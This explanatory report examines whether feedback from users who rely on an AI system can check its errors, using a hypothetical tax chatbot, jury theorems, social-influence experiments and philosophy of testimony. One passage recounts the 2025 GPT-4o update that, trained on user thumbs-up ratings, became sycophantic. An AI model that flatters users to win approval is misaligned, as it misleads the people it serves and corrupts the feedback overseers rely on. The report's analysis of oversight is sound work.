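# Can users who depend on an AI system still check it? Correlated errors in user feedback

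## What does it mean for users to check an AI system?

Developers and regulators learn about an AI system's faults partly from its users, who rate answers, correct them, complain about them and report harm. Developers treat this feedback as evidence of how well the system works, but many people use an AI system because they cannot answer the question themselves, and some of them learned what they know about the subject from the same system. Their feedback can repeat the system's errors, and a developer who only counts reports may mistake the repetition for confirmation. A user is *dependent* if the system that gave an answer also shaped the user's judgement of that answer. The value of a check by dependent users depends mostly on whether they make errors on the same cases as the system.

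### User reports and their uses

A user report is anything a user says or does that someone takes as evidence of the system's quality. Some reports are explicit, such as a thumbs-down, a corrected label or an incident form. Others are implicit. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) gives the example of recommender systems, which update on what users do without asking them anything. Chatbot conversations contain both kinds. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts the feedback in chat logs into five categories: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and expressing approval. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang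 and Choi, 2025) uses similar feedback because asking users for it directly can disrupt them.

Much of this feedback has nothing to do with error. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe was a fine answer to the original question, even though the follow-up looks like a correction. When they had a language model sort the negative feedback, it classified only 47.9% of the cases as relevant to everyone who might ask the same thing.

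Reporting an error is also less formal than what regulators mean by human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation designates people, trains them and gives them the means to intervene. Ordinary users have no such assignment and report errors if they happen to notice them and think reporting is worth the trouble. Their reports can still inform formal oversight. In one example from the paper, a hospital compliance officer orders the retraining of a model in response to patient reports.

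Developers use the reports to monitor a system after release, to measure its accuracy and to train its successor. European law covers monitoring in some detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, an annotated copy of part of the EU's AI Act, defines post-market monitoring as activities by which providers "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" to find out whether anything needs correcting. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which shows the Act as it stood in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Some of that data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system in operation and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice covers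 the most advanced general-purpose models. Its examples of monitoring methods, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and public leaderboards.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an episode that involved all three uses. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It trained the update partly with a new reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, reasoning that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Before launch, a small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage helped OpenAI decide to release it. After launch, the company watched early usage and feedback, concluded within days that the model had become too eager to please, and withdrew the update.

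A report can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another. Monitoring can succeed with a single well-founded complaint, because that is enough to start an investigation. For measurement, one such complaint among thousands of mistaken approvals changes almost nothing, because the developer needs to know how often users err and in which direction. Training is even more vulnerable to mistaken approvals, because it makes the model more likely to produce whatever users approved, whether or not they were right.

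### The tax assistant

This report uses a hypothetical chatbot that helps people with their tax returns as an example throughout. The chatbot's answers are accurate on most questions but always wrong on one deduction. The law allows only self-employed people to claim it, but the chatbot's answer is that salaried employees can too. The error is systematic, meaning that the same question always gets the same wrong answer, so users can't detect it by asking again.

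Between the rule in the tax code and the feedback that reaches the developer lie two intermediate steps:

truth → system's answer → user's belief → user's report

An error can occur at every arrow. The answer can misstate the law. The user can believe a wrong answer or doubt a right one. The report can misstate the belief, because people stay silent out of indifference or rate something other than correctness. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how a company improved its chat characters in production, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question, then give one at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Such a rating reflects the user's mood as much as any belief about the answer.

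To check the assistant, users need a path from the truth to their beliefs that does not run through its answer. If the chain were the only path, whatever they believed about the deduction would come from the assistant, and their reports would carry its answer back to the developer. Four users of the tax assistant differ in whether they have a second path.

The accountant has known the rule for years from professional training. She reads the answer, sees that it is wrong and sends a correction.

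The trusting filer has no view of his own about the deduction. He asks, gets a clear and confident answer, claims the deduction and gives the answer a thumbs-up.

The pupil has used the assistant for two years to learn how taxes work. She does have a view of her own, and she compares the answer with it. The two agree because she learned the rule from the assistant. She also gives a thumbs-up, and hers looks like an informed person's approval.

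The penalised filer starts out like the trusting filer and also gives the answer a thumbs-up. Months later, the tax authority sends him a penalty letter, and he files a complaint. The letter is his second path, but it arrives after he has rated the answer, so the developer now has two reports from him about the same answer, one of which is wrong.

### Two objection rates

How well a group of users checks an AI system depends on how often they object when its answer is wrong and how often they object when it is right. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, a framework for judging how well someone tells a signal from noise, to the detection of AI errors. It separates a person's *sensitivity*, the ability to detect errors, from *response bias*, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of apparent evidence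 for one. An accountant who spots every mistake but seldom reports them has high sensitivity and a strong bias towards silence, so to the developer she can look much like someone who noticed nothing.

Papers differ in how they define "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, defines the hit rate as the share of errors that the overseer rejects and the false-alarm rate as the share of correct recommendations that it rejects. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is correct advice that a person accepts and a false alarm is incorrect advice that they accept, and both rates cover only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. A high false-alarm rate therefore means many needless complaints under the first definition, but under the second it means that people often accept incorrect advice. The term "objection rate" avoids this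 confusion.

Objections help a developer find wrong answers only if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong (the figures here and below are illustrative). If users object to 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the developer receives 60 justified objections and 45 unjustified ones, so an answer that draws an objection is wrong 57% of the time, compared with 10% for an answer picked at random. If users object to 60% of all answers, whether right or wrong, the developer receives 600 objections, and 10% of them concern wrong answers, the same share as among answers picked at random. Users who never object also give the developer no information about which answers are wrong, but their silence is easier to mistake for a sign that the answers are right.

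Even a justified objection can be an accident, since someone who distrusts everything will sometimes object to real errors. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore separately counts "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer also names the requirement that the answer violated. The accountant's correction would count as one if it cited the self-employment rule, but a thumbs-down alone would not.

An average over all questions can also hide users' failure to object to an important error. The tax assistant's users may readily object when it adds up a column wrongly, which raises their overall rate of objection to wrong answers. But the trusting filer and the pupil never object to the wrong answer about the deduction. The pupil's feedback could also do harm if the developer fixed that error, because she would object to the correct answer for contradicting what the assistant had taught her.

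### Independent and correlated errors

Two parties' errors are *conditionally independent* if, among cases with the same correct answer, an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. *Correlated errors* fall on the same cases more often than conditionally independent errors would. The definition compares cases with the same correct answer because any two competent judges will give similar answers simply by both being right, even if their errors are unrelated.

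Suppose the tax assistant and a user judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each is right on 900, and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The table shows how their judgements could be distributed.

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | 810 if independent, 860 if correlated | 90 if independent, 40 if correlated |
| **Assistant wrong** | 90 if independent, 40 if correlated | 10 if independent, 60 if correlated |

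The row and column totals are the same in both versions, so the correlated user is exactly as accurate as the independent one. But she is a much worse check on the assistant. If each user objects whenever her own judgement differs from the assistant's, the independent user objects to 90 of the 100 wrong answers and the correlated user to 40. The two women would get the same mark on a tax law exam, so an exam would not reveal this difference.

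It is tempting to read correlation straight off the rate of agreement. The correlated pair agrees on 920 questions and the independent pair on 820, so high agreement seems a warning sign. But accurate parties agree often whatever the relation between them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks make the same mistakes, write the agreement to expect from two independent parties with accuracies *p* and *q* as

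*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. At 95% accuracy each this comes to 90.5%, a figure that *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a later work on vision models, uses to make the same point. At 96% each it is 92.3%, slightly more than the correlated pair in the table. A developer who sees 92% agreement could be looking at two excellent independent judges or at two good ones who share most of their mistakes.

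To separate the cases, Geirhos and colleagues subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the largest possible difference. They call the result, a version of Cohen's kappa, error consistency. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they overlap completely. For the correlated pair, it is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

The expected agreement depends on both accuracies, which nobody can compute without knowing which answers were right. That is often what the user reports were supposed to show. The general kappa formula in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) has the same form, and Cohen's version needs no answer key because it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater says yes. But Cohen's kappa doesn't isolate correlated errors. If half the true answers are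 yes, the independent pair in the table scores 0.64 purely because both parties are usually right.

### How errors come to coincide

Geirhos and colleagues cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation implies at least an indirect causal link, even though it does not show that one thing causes the other. When users' errors match the system's, several such links are possible, and they call for different remedies.

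*Deference* means accepting the system's answer on the case at hand without judging it separately, as the trusting filer does. Psychologists study a closely related tendency called automation bias, in which people follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. *Learning from the system* means acquiring lasting beliefs or standards from it and applying them to later answers, as the pupil does. She may check every answer carefully, but she checks it against what the system taught her.

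One way to tell the two apart is to ask for a *blind judgement*, which the user makes before seeing the assistant's answer or without seeing it at all. Without the answer, the trusting filer has to guess about the deduction or look up the rule, and any mistake he makes is his own. The pupil will write down the assistant's rule from memory, because hiding the answer keeps her from deferring to it but doesn't remove what she has already learned.

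Errors can also coincide because the user and the assistant relied on the same *outside source*. Suppose the mistake about the deduction began in a popular tax guide that was in the assistant's training data, and the accountant had studied from the same guide as a student. She would then approve the wrong answer without having taken anything from the assistant. Although she is not a dependent user, she would be no better a check on this question than the pupil.

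Shared difficulty has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy, and the assistant and the user each get 99% of them right. The other half are hard, and each gets 81% right. Both still average 90%, and their errors are independent within each half. But they are both wrong on about 18 questions overall, compared with 10 if their errors were independent across the whole set. Some overlap is likely wherever the same questions are hard for people and machines, so it doesn't prove that users deferred to the assistant or the reverse.

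The same links also make users' errors correlated with one another. If the assistant's answer about the deduction is wrong and 500 filers approve it because each of them deferred to the assistant, the developer has 500 reports that repeat one mistake. The effective number of reports is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the correlated ones, and it can be far below the number in the database.

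## When does agreement among many people count as evidence?

A thousand reports are much better evidence than ten if the people behind them make unrelated mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a version of this claim in 1785. A developer who simply counts reports takes the assumptions of his theorem for granted.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

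The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes Condorcet's problem as a group's choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. His theorem assumes that the voters choose independently and that each has the same probability, greater than 1/2, of choosing correctly. Under those assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

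To see where independence comes in, suppose that 2*m* + 1 people have voted and two more join them. The newcomers can change the result only if the margin was a single vote. They rescue the right answer if it was one vote behind and both of them are right. They defeat it if it was one vote ahead and both of them are wrong. For independent voters, the probabilities are

rescue: *C* × *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ᵐ⁺¹ × *p*²

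defeat: *C* × *p*ᵐ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ᵐ × (1 − *p*)²

where *C*, the number of ways in which such a close vote can come about, is the same in both lines. Dividing one by the other leaves *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.6, a rescue is 1.5 times as likely as a defeat, so every additional pair of voters helps.

The factor *p*² is correct only if the newcomers are equally likely to be right whether or not the others were wrong. Conditional independence guarantees this. But suppose the newcomers asked the same tax assistant as everyone else. If the right answer is behind because the assistant gave a wrong one, the newcomers will probably give the wrong answer too, and the right answer will stay behind.

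If *p* is below 1/2, the ratio falls below 1, and a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. Suppose most people who have never used the assistant would wrongly guess that salaried employees can claim the deduction. Polling more of them would strengthen the support for that answer, even though nobody had influenced anyone else.

### The effective number of reports

To find out how much a developer should discount reports from users who share a source of error, give each report a value, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that, once the truth is fixed, every value has variance σ² and any two values have correlation ρ. The average of *n* reports then has variance

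(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The 1 in the second bracket comes from the reports' own variances, and the rest comes from the way each report varies together with the *n* − 1 others. The average of *m* independent reports has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number of reports = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent users is about 9.9. For any positive correlation ρ, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as more users report. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million users provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

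| Correlation ρ | 10 reports | 100 reports | 1,000 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household or village. Its size depends on how the reports are spread across questions. Suppose a developer has 10,000 reports, and reports on the same question have a correlation of 0.5 while reports on different questions have none (the figures are illustrative). If there are 100 reports on each of 100 questions, they are worth 198 independent ones. If there are 10 reports on each of 1,000 questions, they are worth about 1,818. A developer measuring the tax assistant's overall accuracy therefore learns much more from a few reports on each of many questions than from many reports on each of a few.

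The formula describes only how much an average would vary by chance, and an average can be very stable and still be wrong. If every user learned the same false rule about the deduction, their feedback would give the developer a precise but wrong average.

The developer also cannot treat the effective number as the size of a jury and apply Condorcet's theorem, because the majority's accuracy depends on how the correlation arises. Imagine two very large crowds in which each member is right 60% of the time and any two members' reports have a correlation of 0.1 (again illustrative). In the first crowd, members follow a common rumour on a tenth of the questions and judge independently on the rest. If the rumours are right 60% of the time, the majority is right on 96% of all questions. In the second crowd, members always judge independently, but each gets 75.5% of the easier half of the questions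 right and only 44.5% of the harder half. The majority is right on every easier question and wrong on every harder one, so its accuracy is 50%, compared with 60% for a single member.

Researchers have studied correlated votes since at least Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991). Kaniovski (2008) proved two theorems that fit the example of the two crowds. The first shows that positive correlation makes a jury less reliable, and that adding jurors can reduce its reliability until the jury reaches a certain size. The second identifies a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on the jury's reliability. A developer therefore needs to know both how strong the correlation is and on which questions the errors coincide.

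### Copying an AI that is usually right

When users defer to an AI, their errors coincide on the questions it gets wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. Each user copies its answer with probability *d* and otherwise judges alone, with a 60% chance of being right whether or not the AI is right.

When the AI is wrong, a user is right only by judging independently and correctly, which has probability 0.6(1 − *d*). The majority of a very large group is then right if this probability exceeds 0.5, which requires *d* to be below 1/6. When the AI is right, each user is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4*d*, which is always above 0.5, so the majority is right too. When *d* is above 1/6, the majority therefore always agrees with the AI, and its accuracy is the AI's own 90%.

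| Probability of copying *d* | Accuracy of one user | Users who are right when the AI is wrong | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 30% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 6% | 90% |

Copying the AI makes each user more accurate, since the AI knows more than they do. A company that tested its users one at a time would see their accuracy rise steadily, even as their majority vote stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

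At *d* = 0.2, the majority of a large crowd of users never contradicts the AI, yet the correlation between two users' reports is only about 0.016, because users still make most of their errors independently. By the formula for the effective number, the crowd is equivalent to about 62 independent users, so the overall correlation gives little indication of the problem.

For users who are right with probability *p* when they judge alone, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*p*), a result that also appears in work on juries with an opinion leader. If users are right 90% of the time, as the AI is, they can copy it up to 44% of the time before their majority stops correcting it. If they are right 55% of the time, the limit is 9%. A crowd of realistic size has to stay some way below the threshold to correct the AI reliably. At *d* = 0.1, a majority of 101 users catches only about 79% of the AI's errors, although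 a much larger crowd would catch nearly all of them.

The assumption that users stay 60% accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong is optimistic, since some of those questions are hard for everyone. If unaided users were right at most half the time on them, the threshold for safe copying would be zero.

However, the threshold applies only to majorities, and a developer can also look at the size of the minority. At *d* = 0.5, 30% of users disagree with the AI when it is wrong and 20% when it is right. With thousands of users per question, that difference would be easy to see. But the developer would have to know the usual level of disagreement and be willing to investigate answers that 70% of users endorse.

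### Jurors who share the same evidence

Users can reach the same limit without copying anyone's conclusion. The jurors in a trial may all think for themselves, but they hear the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, even a thousand careful jurors are likely to make the same mistake.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, replaced Condorcet's picture, in which each vote depends directly on the truth, with a chain:

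truth → shared evidence → votes

In this model, the votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth alone, because misleading evidence pushes all of them in the same direction. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. Even a huge jury can therefore at best match one ideal reader of the evidence.

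A similar limit applies to people who learned tax law from the AI tax assistant they are checking. Suppose thousands of them each judge its answers carefully and alone. If 10% of its lessons were wrong, the majority will be wrong on the questions those lessons covered, however many people there are. An accountant with her own training has evidence that did not come from the assistant, so the limit does not apply to a crowd of people like her.

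Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue more generally that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. Holding fixed whatever the voters have in common can often restore independence. For example, if we consider only the trials in which the jury heard a particular lying witness, the jurors' remaining errors may be unrelated. But most jurors are wrong in those trials, so the assumption that each is right more often than not fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified premises, though they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

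Even the weaker claim needs a premise. It holds if, for any given margin, questions on which people do better than a coin toss by that margin are at least as common as questions on which they do worse by the same margin. The imaginary crowd that got 75.5% of easier questions and 44.5% of harder ones right became less accurate as it grew because it had no questions with 55.5% accuracy to balance those with 44.5%.

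### Experiments on social influence

These theorems concern people who vote for one of two options. Most experiments on what happens when people learn each other's answers have used numerical estimates instead, and the best-known results seem to conflict.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, split 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They estimated each number five times and earned money for coming close. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing about the others' estimates for the remaining two.

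Before any exchange, the groups did well as measured by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large guesses. Many students misjudged the order of magnitude, and a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average up to 838 murders, when the true number was 198. The geometric mean was 174. On a logarithmic scale, the groups' average was closer to the truth than an individual's estimate in 77.1% of cases.

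Once students saw other students' estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group from 0, if the truth lay outside all its estimates, to 6, if it lay between the two middle ones. Groups that exchanged information scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Students in the groups that exchanged information also became more confident.

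An identity that Lorenz and colleagues used shows what this convergence did and did not change:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance of the group's average from the truth, average individual error is the mean squared distance of the members' estimates from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people estimate 80 and 140, for an average of 110. If they talk and settle on 105 and 115, both are closer to the truth, and the average individual error falls from 1,000 to 125. But their average is still 110, so the collective error stays at 100. The new estimates are also more misleading to an outsider, because they suggest that the truth lies between 105 and 115, whereas the old range of 80 to 140 included it.

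In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether the outcome depends on who influences whom. They ran 13 trials with 1,040 people in networks of 40, plus control groups with another 320 people who saw no one else's answers. In the decentralised networks, each person had four neighbours. In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to the 39 others, who had no other connections. Participants estimated things like the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a photograph who wore hats. They then had two chances to revise their estimates, each time after seeing the average of their neighbours' estimates. The screens looked the same in both kinds of network, so nobody could tell which kind they were in.

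To compare questions, Becker and colleagues measured spread and error in standard deviations of the initial estimates. In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell from 0.96 to 0.55, much as in Zurich. But the error of the group's average also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62, with a decrease in 12 of the 13 trials. The average individual error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. In the control groups, the error of the group's average fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, so a second and third try at the question does not explain the improvement.

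The Zurich groups were also decentralised, since every student's estimate counted equally in what the others saw, so the shape of the network does not seem to explain the difference between the two experiments. Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), includes simulations with the Zurich data, which indicate that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he later found. Lorenz and colleagues reported in a footnote that collective error did decline slightly, especially when students saw the group's average. They suspected this was luck, because most students had guessed too low and the inflated average drew them upwards.

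Part of the improvement in Becker's experiment had a more reliable cause. People whose first estimates were further from the truth changed them more, even after he accounted for how far those estimates were from their neighbours'. This moved the group's average toward the more accurate estimates. The more strongly a decentralised group showed this pattern on a question, the more its average improved. Social influence helped because participants had formed their own estimates before seeing anyone else's, and the more accurate participants changed theirs less.

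Almaatouq and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's shape on the outcome depends on the estimates people start with. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes what happens when a crowd starts with a shared bias. Its members move towards the most common estimates, so the estimates cluster even more tightly around the wrong value and look like agreement.

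The two experiments are therefore compatible. Convergence alone is not evidence that a group is right or wrong. It improves the group's judgement if it gives more weight to informed members; otherwise it only adds the appearance of certainty.

### An AI at the centre of the network

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) identifies centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. In the star networks, the effect of social influence on each question depended on the central person, and on average it did not reliably improve or worsen the group's estimate. Becker reports a correlation of 0.92 between how far that person's first estimate was from the group's average and how far the group then moved. Better-informed people's tendency to stay closer to their first estimates had helped the decentralised groups, but it had no significant effect in the star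 networks.

Thousands of people who consult the same AI system form a similar star, even if they never meet. The model that Becker used for his networks, which goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot, shows what follows. A person revises an estimate by the rule

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of neighbours' estimates

where α is the weight the person gives to their own view. If the only neighbour is the AI, and its answer is the same for everyone, the average over a very large crowd has an error of

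α × (crowd's average error without the AI) + (1 − α) × (AI's error).

This expression does not include the number of users. For example, suppose the correct tax refund is $1,000, and people who work it out alone scatter evenly around that figure. The assistant's answer is $1,500, and users give their own estimate a weight of 0.6 and the assistant's answer a weight of 0.4. Their average will be about $1,200, whether there are a thousand users or a million. Adding users averages out the scatter in their own estimates but not the $200 error that came from the assistant.

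An AI system is in one respect an even stronger centre than the person in the experiment. The central participant saw the average estimate of the 39 others and revised, and the average error of these central participants fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The tax assistant answers without having seen what its users would have estimated alone. Chatbots vary their wording and some of their mistakes from one user to the next, which makes the network slightly less centralised, but a systematic error such as the one about the deduction reaches everyone who asks.

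Becker and colleagues picked the central person at random, whereas people consult an AI because it knows more than they do, which is a fair reason to expect better answers. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* reports that groups perform well when their members' influence reflects their skill. In its simulations, groups that mix good and bad performers eventually do better by discussion than by averaging independent estimates, because members learn who performs best and follow them. Someone who only wants a correct tax return may do well to follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

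But reports are meant to expose cases where the assistant is wrong, and a good average record does not help with those. When the central person's estimate pulled a star network towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it pulled the other way, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The spread of estimates in these networks shrank about as much as in the decentralised ones. A developer who saw only the final estimates would have seen closer agreement either way.

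## Does the approval of someone who relied on the AI add any evidence?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks his memory by picturing the timetable page. If he misremembers the time, he may well misremember the page too. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to confirm a story in it. He writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent".

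A second copy of a newspaper is no evidence for a story in it, because the copy would contain the same words if the story were false. The trusting filer's thumbs-up seems similar, since he would have approved the tax assistant's answer whether or not it was right. But people, unlike newspapers, can choose whom to believe and can balk at an implausible claim. Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people learn from the word of others, disagree about how much evidence a trusting person's agreement adds.

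### Goldman's argument

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because they share his beliefs, the followers are exactly as reliable as he is. If he is right 90% of the time, so is each of them. Goldman argues that their agreement still adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

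His argument uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. The argument has four steps:

1. New evidence should change an observer's confidence in a claim by as much as its likelihood ratio warrants.
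2. If a source and a follower both accept the claim, the ratio for the two together is the source's own ratio multiplied by

P(follower accepts, given that the source accepts and the claim is true) / P(follower accepts, given that the source accepts and the claim is false).

3. A blind follower accepts whatever the source accepts, so both of these probabilities are 1, and so is their ratio.
4. The observer is therefore left with the source's ratio alone, and the follower has added nothing.

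The same reasoning applies to people who follow the source only some of the time. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to 40% of the assistant's answers, based only on his mood. Nobody can predict his ratings, but the ratio is 0.4/0.4, still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the source.

A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to accept the source's claim when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. The follower can form the belief without relying on the source, as a second eyewitness does. Or the follower can listen to the source's reasons, look for objections the source overlooked, and agree only after answering them.

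An observer also needs some reason to think that the condition holds. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejected this default because people who work in the same field often take their views from the same third party. A developer has even less reason to assume that a user's rating is independent of the AI's answer, since the user has normally just read that answer.

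### Followers who choose whom to trust

Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, denies that the principle behind this argument is true in general. He accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but thinks Goldman's formal argument for the principle depends on an illegitimate assumption.

Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describes one of his examples. A weather forecaster predicts a cold day, and several sensible people believe her because they know her record. They would have repeated her forecast whether or not it was right, so by Goldman's argument their agreement adds no evidence that the day will be cold. But they may be good judges of forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting, and someone who knows nothing about her can learn from them that she deserves to be believed.

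Suppose a newcomer to the town thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. A local resident accepts a good forecaster's predictions 80% of the time and a poor one's 20% of the time, without judging the predictions themselves. If the newcomer had no view about the weather, a forecast of cold should make him 75% confident that the day will be cold, and learning that the local accepts the forecast should raise that to 84%. The local's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, because a correct forecast is more likely than an incorrect one to have come from a good forecaster, whom the local is more likely to believe.

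The newcomer's confidence should never exceed 90%, however many locals agree, because their agreement is evidence only that the forecaster is good, and a good forecaster is still wrong one time in ten. If the newcomer already knew that the forecaster was good, a local's agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8, or 1, and so would add no evidence.

This limits how useful Coady's reply is to a developer. A company that has tested its tax assistant on thousands of questions knows the assistant's average accuracy better than the users who decided to trust it. Their trust may help someone choose between two assistants, but it gives the company no information about whether the answer on the deduction is right.

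### Followers who check the answer

Jennifer Lackey made a different objection in 2013, which Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* with an exam example. A student who cannot solve a logic problem peeks at the papers of three classmates, all equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other. But the student saw Chad copy from Beth, so each answer seems to have the support of only one independent classmate.

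Lackey thinks whether Chad's agreement adds evidence depends on how he copied Beth's answer. His dependence is *autonomous* if he considered how reliable Beth is, watched for signs of error and compared her answer with what he already believed. Such agreement adds support even though his answer rests entirely on hers. If he merely parroted Beth, his agreement adds nothing, but then he was not forming his belief rationally and was never her equal as a source. According to Alves and Posselt, Lackey also gives weight to the responsibility people take on when they assert a borrowed claim. A user who taps a thumbs-up takes on much less responsibility.

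Barnett replies that the value of Chad's agreement as evidence depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. If the observer could be certain in advance that Chad would end up with Beth's answer, his agreement adds nothing. If Chad double-checks the answers he copies but the observer knows he never changes one, his checking is useless to the observer. But if he has a 50% chance of catching and correcting a mistake, his agreement is evidence that Beth's answer is right. Assuming he never changes a right answer, he agrees with all of Beth's right answers and, on average, half of her wrong ones, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2.

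Chad might instead vet Beth and then copy her answer without reading it. In that case, the evidence is his good opinion of her, and an observer who already knows that opinion learns nothing more from seeing him copy.

Agreement can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. Barnett imagines a Chad who rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and copies her otherwise. If Beth is reliable enough, he will be right more often than wrong, but someone who has seen her answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Users who rate at random would produce the same kind of variety, which a developer could mistake for independent judgement.

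Much of this dispute is about which followers to call dependent. If Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes, he satisfies Goldman's condition. The local resident also satisfies it, as long as the newcomer is unsure how good the forecaster is. For a developer, the practical question is whether, given what the developer already knows, users are more likely to approve an answer if it is right than if it is wrong.

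### Testing the tax assistant's users

The accountant's belief about the deduction did not come from the assistant, so both sides of the debate would count her correction as evidence. They would also count her approval of other answers that she can judge from her own training.

The trusting filer's approval gives the developer no evidence, because he is only repeating the assistant's answer and the developer always has the original. Barnett points out that a photocopy adds nothing for someone who has the original, though the original may still help someone who has only the photocopy. The filer's approval could still help a neighbour who has never used the assistant, because if she asks him an ordinary tax question, she will get a copy of an answer that is probably right.

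The pupil is harder to classify. She seems to meet Lackey's conditions, since she pays attention, has background beliefs and compares each answer with them. But she approves the wrong answer on the deduction as surely as a parrot would.

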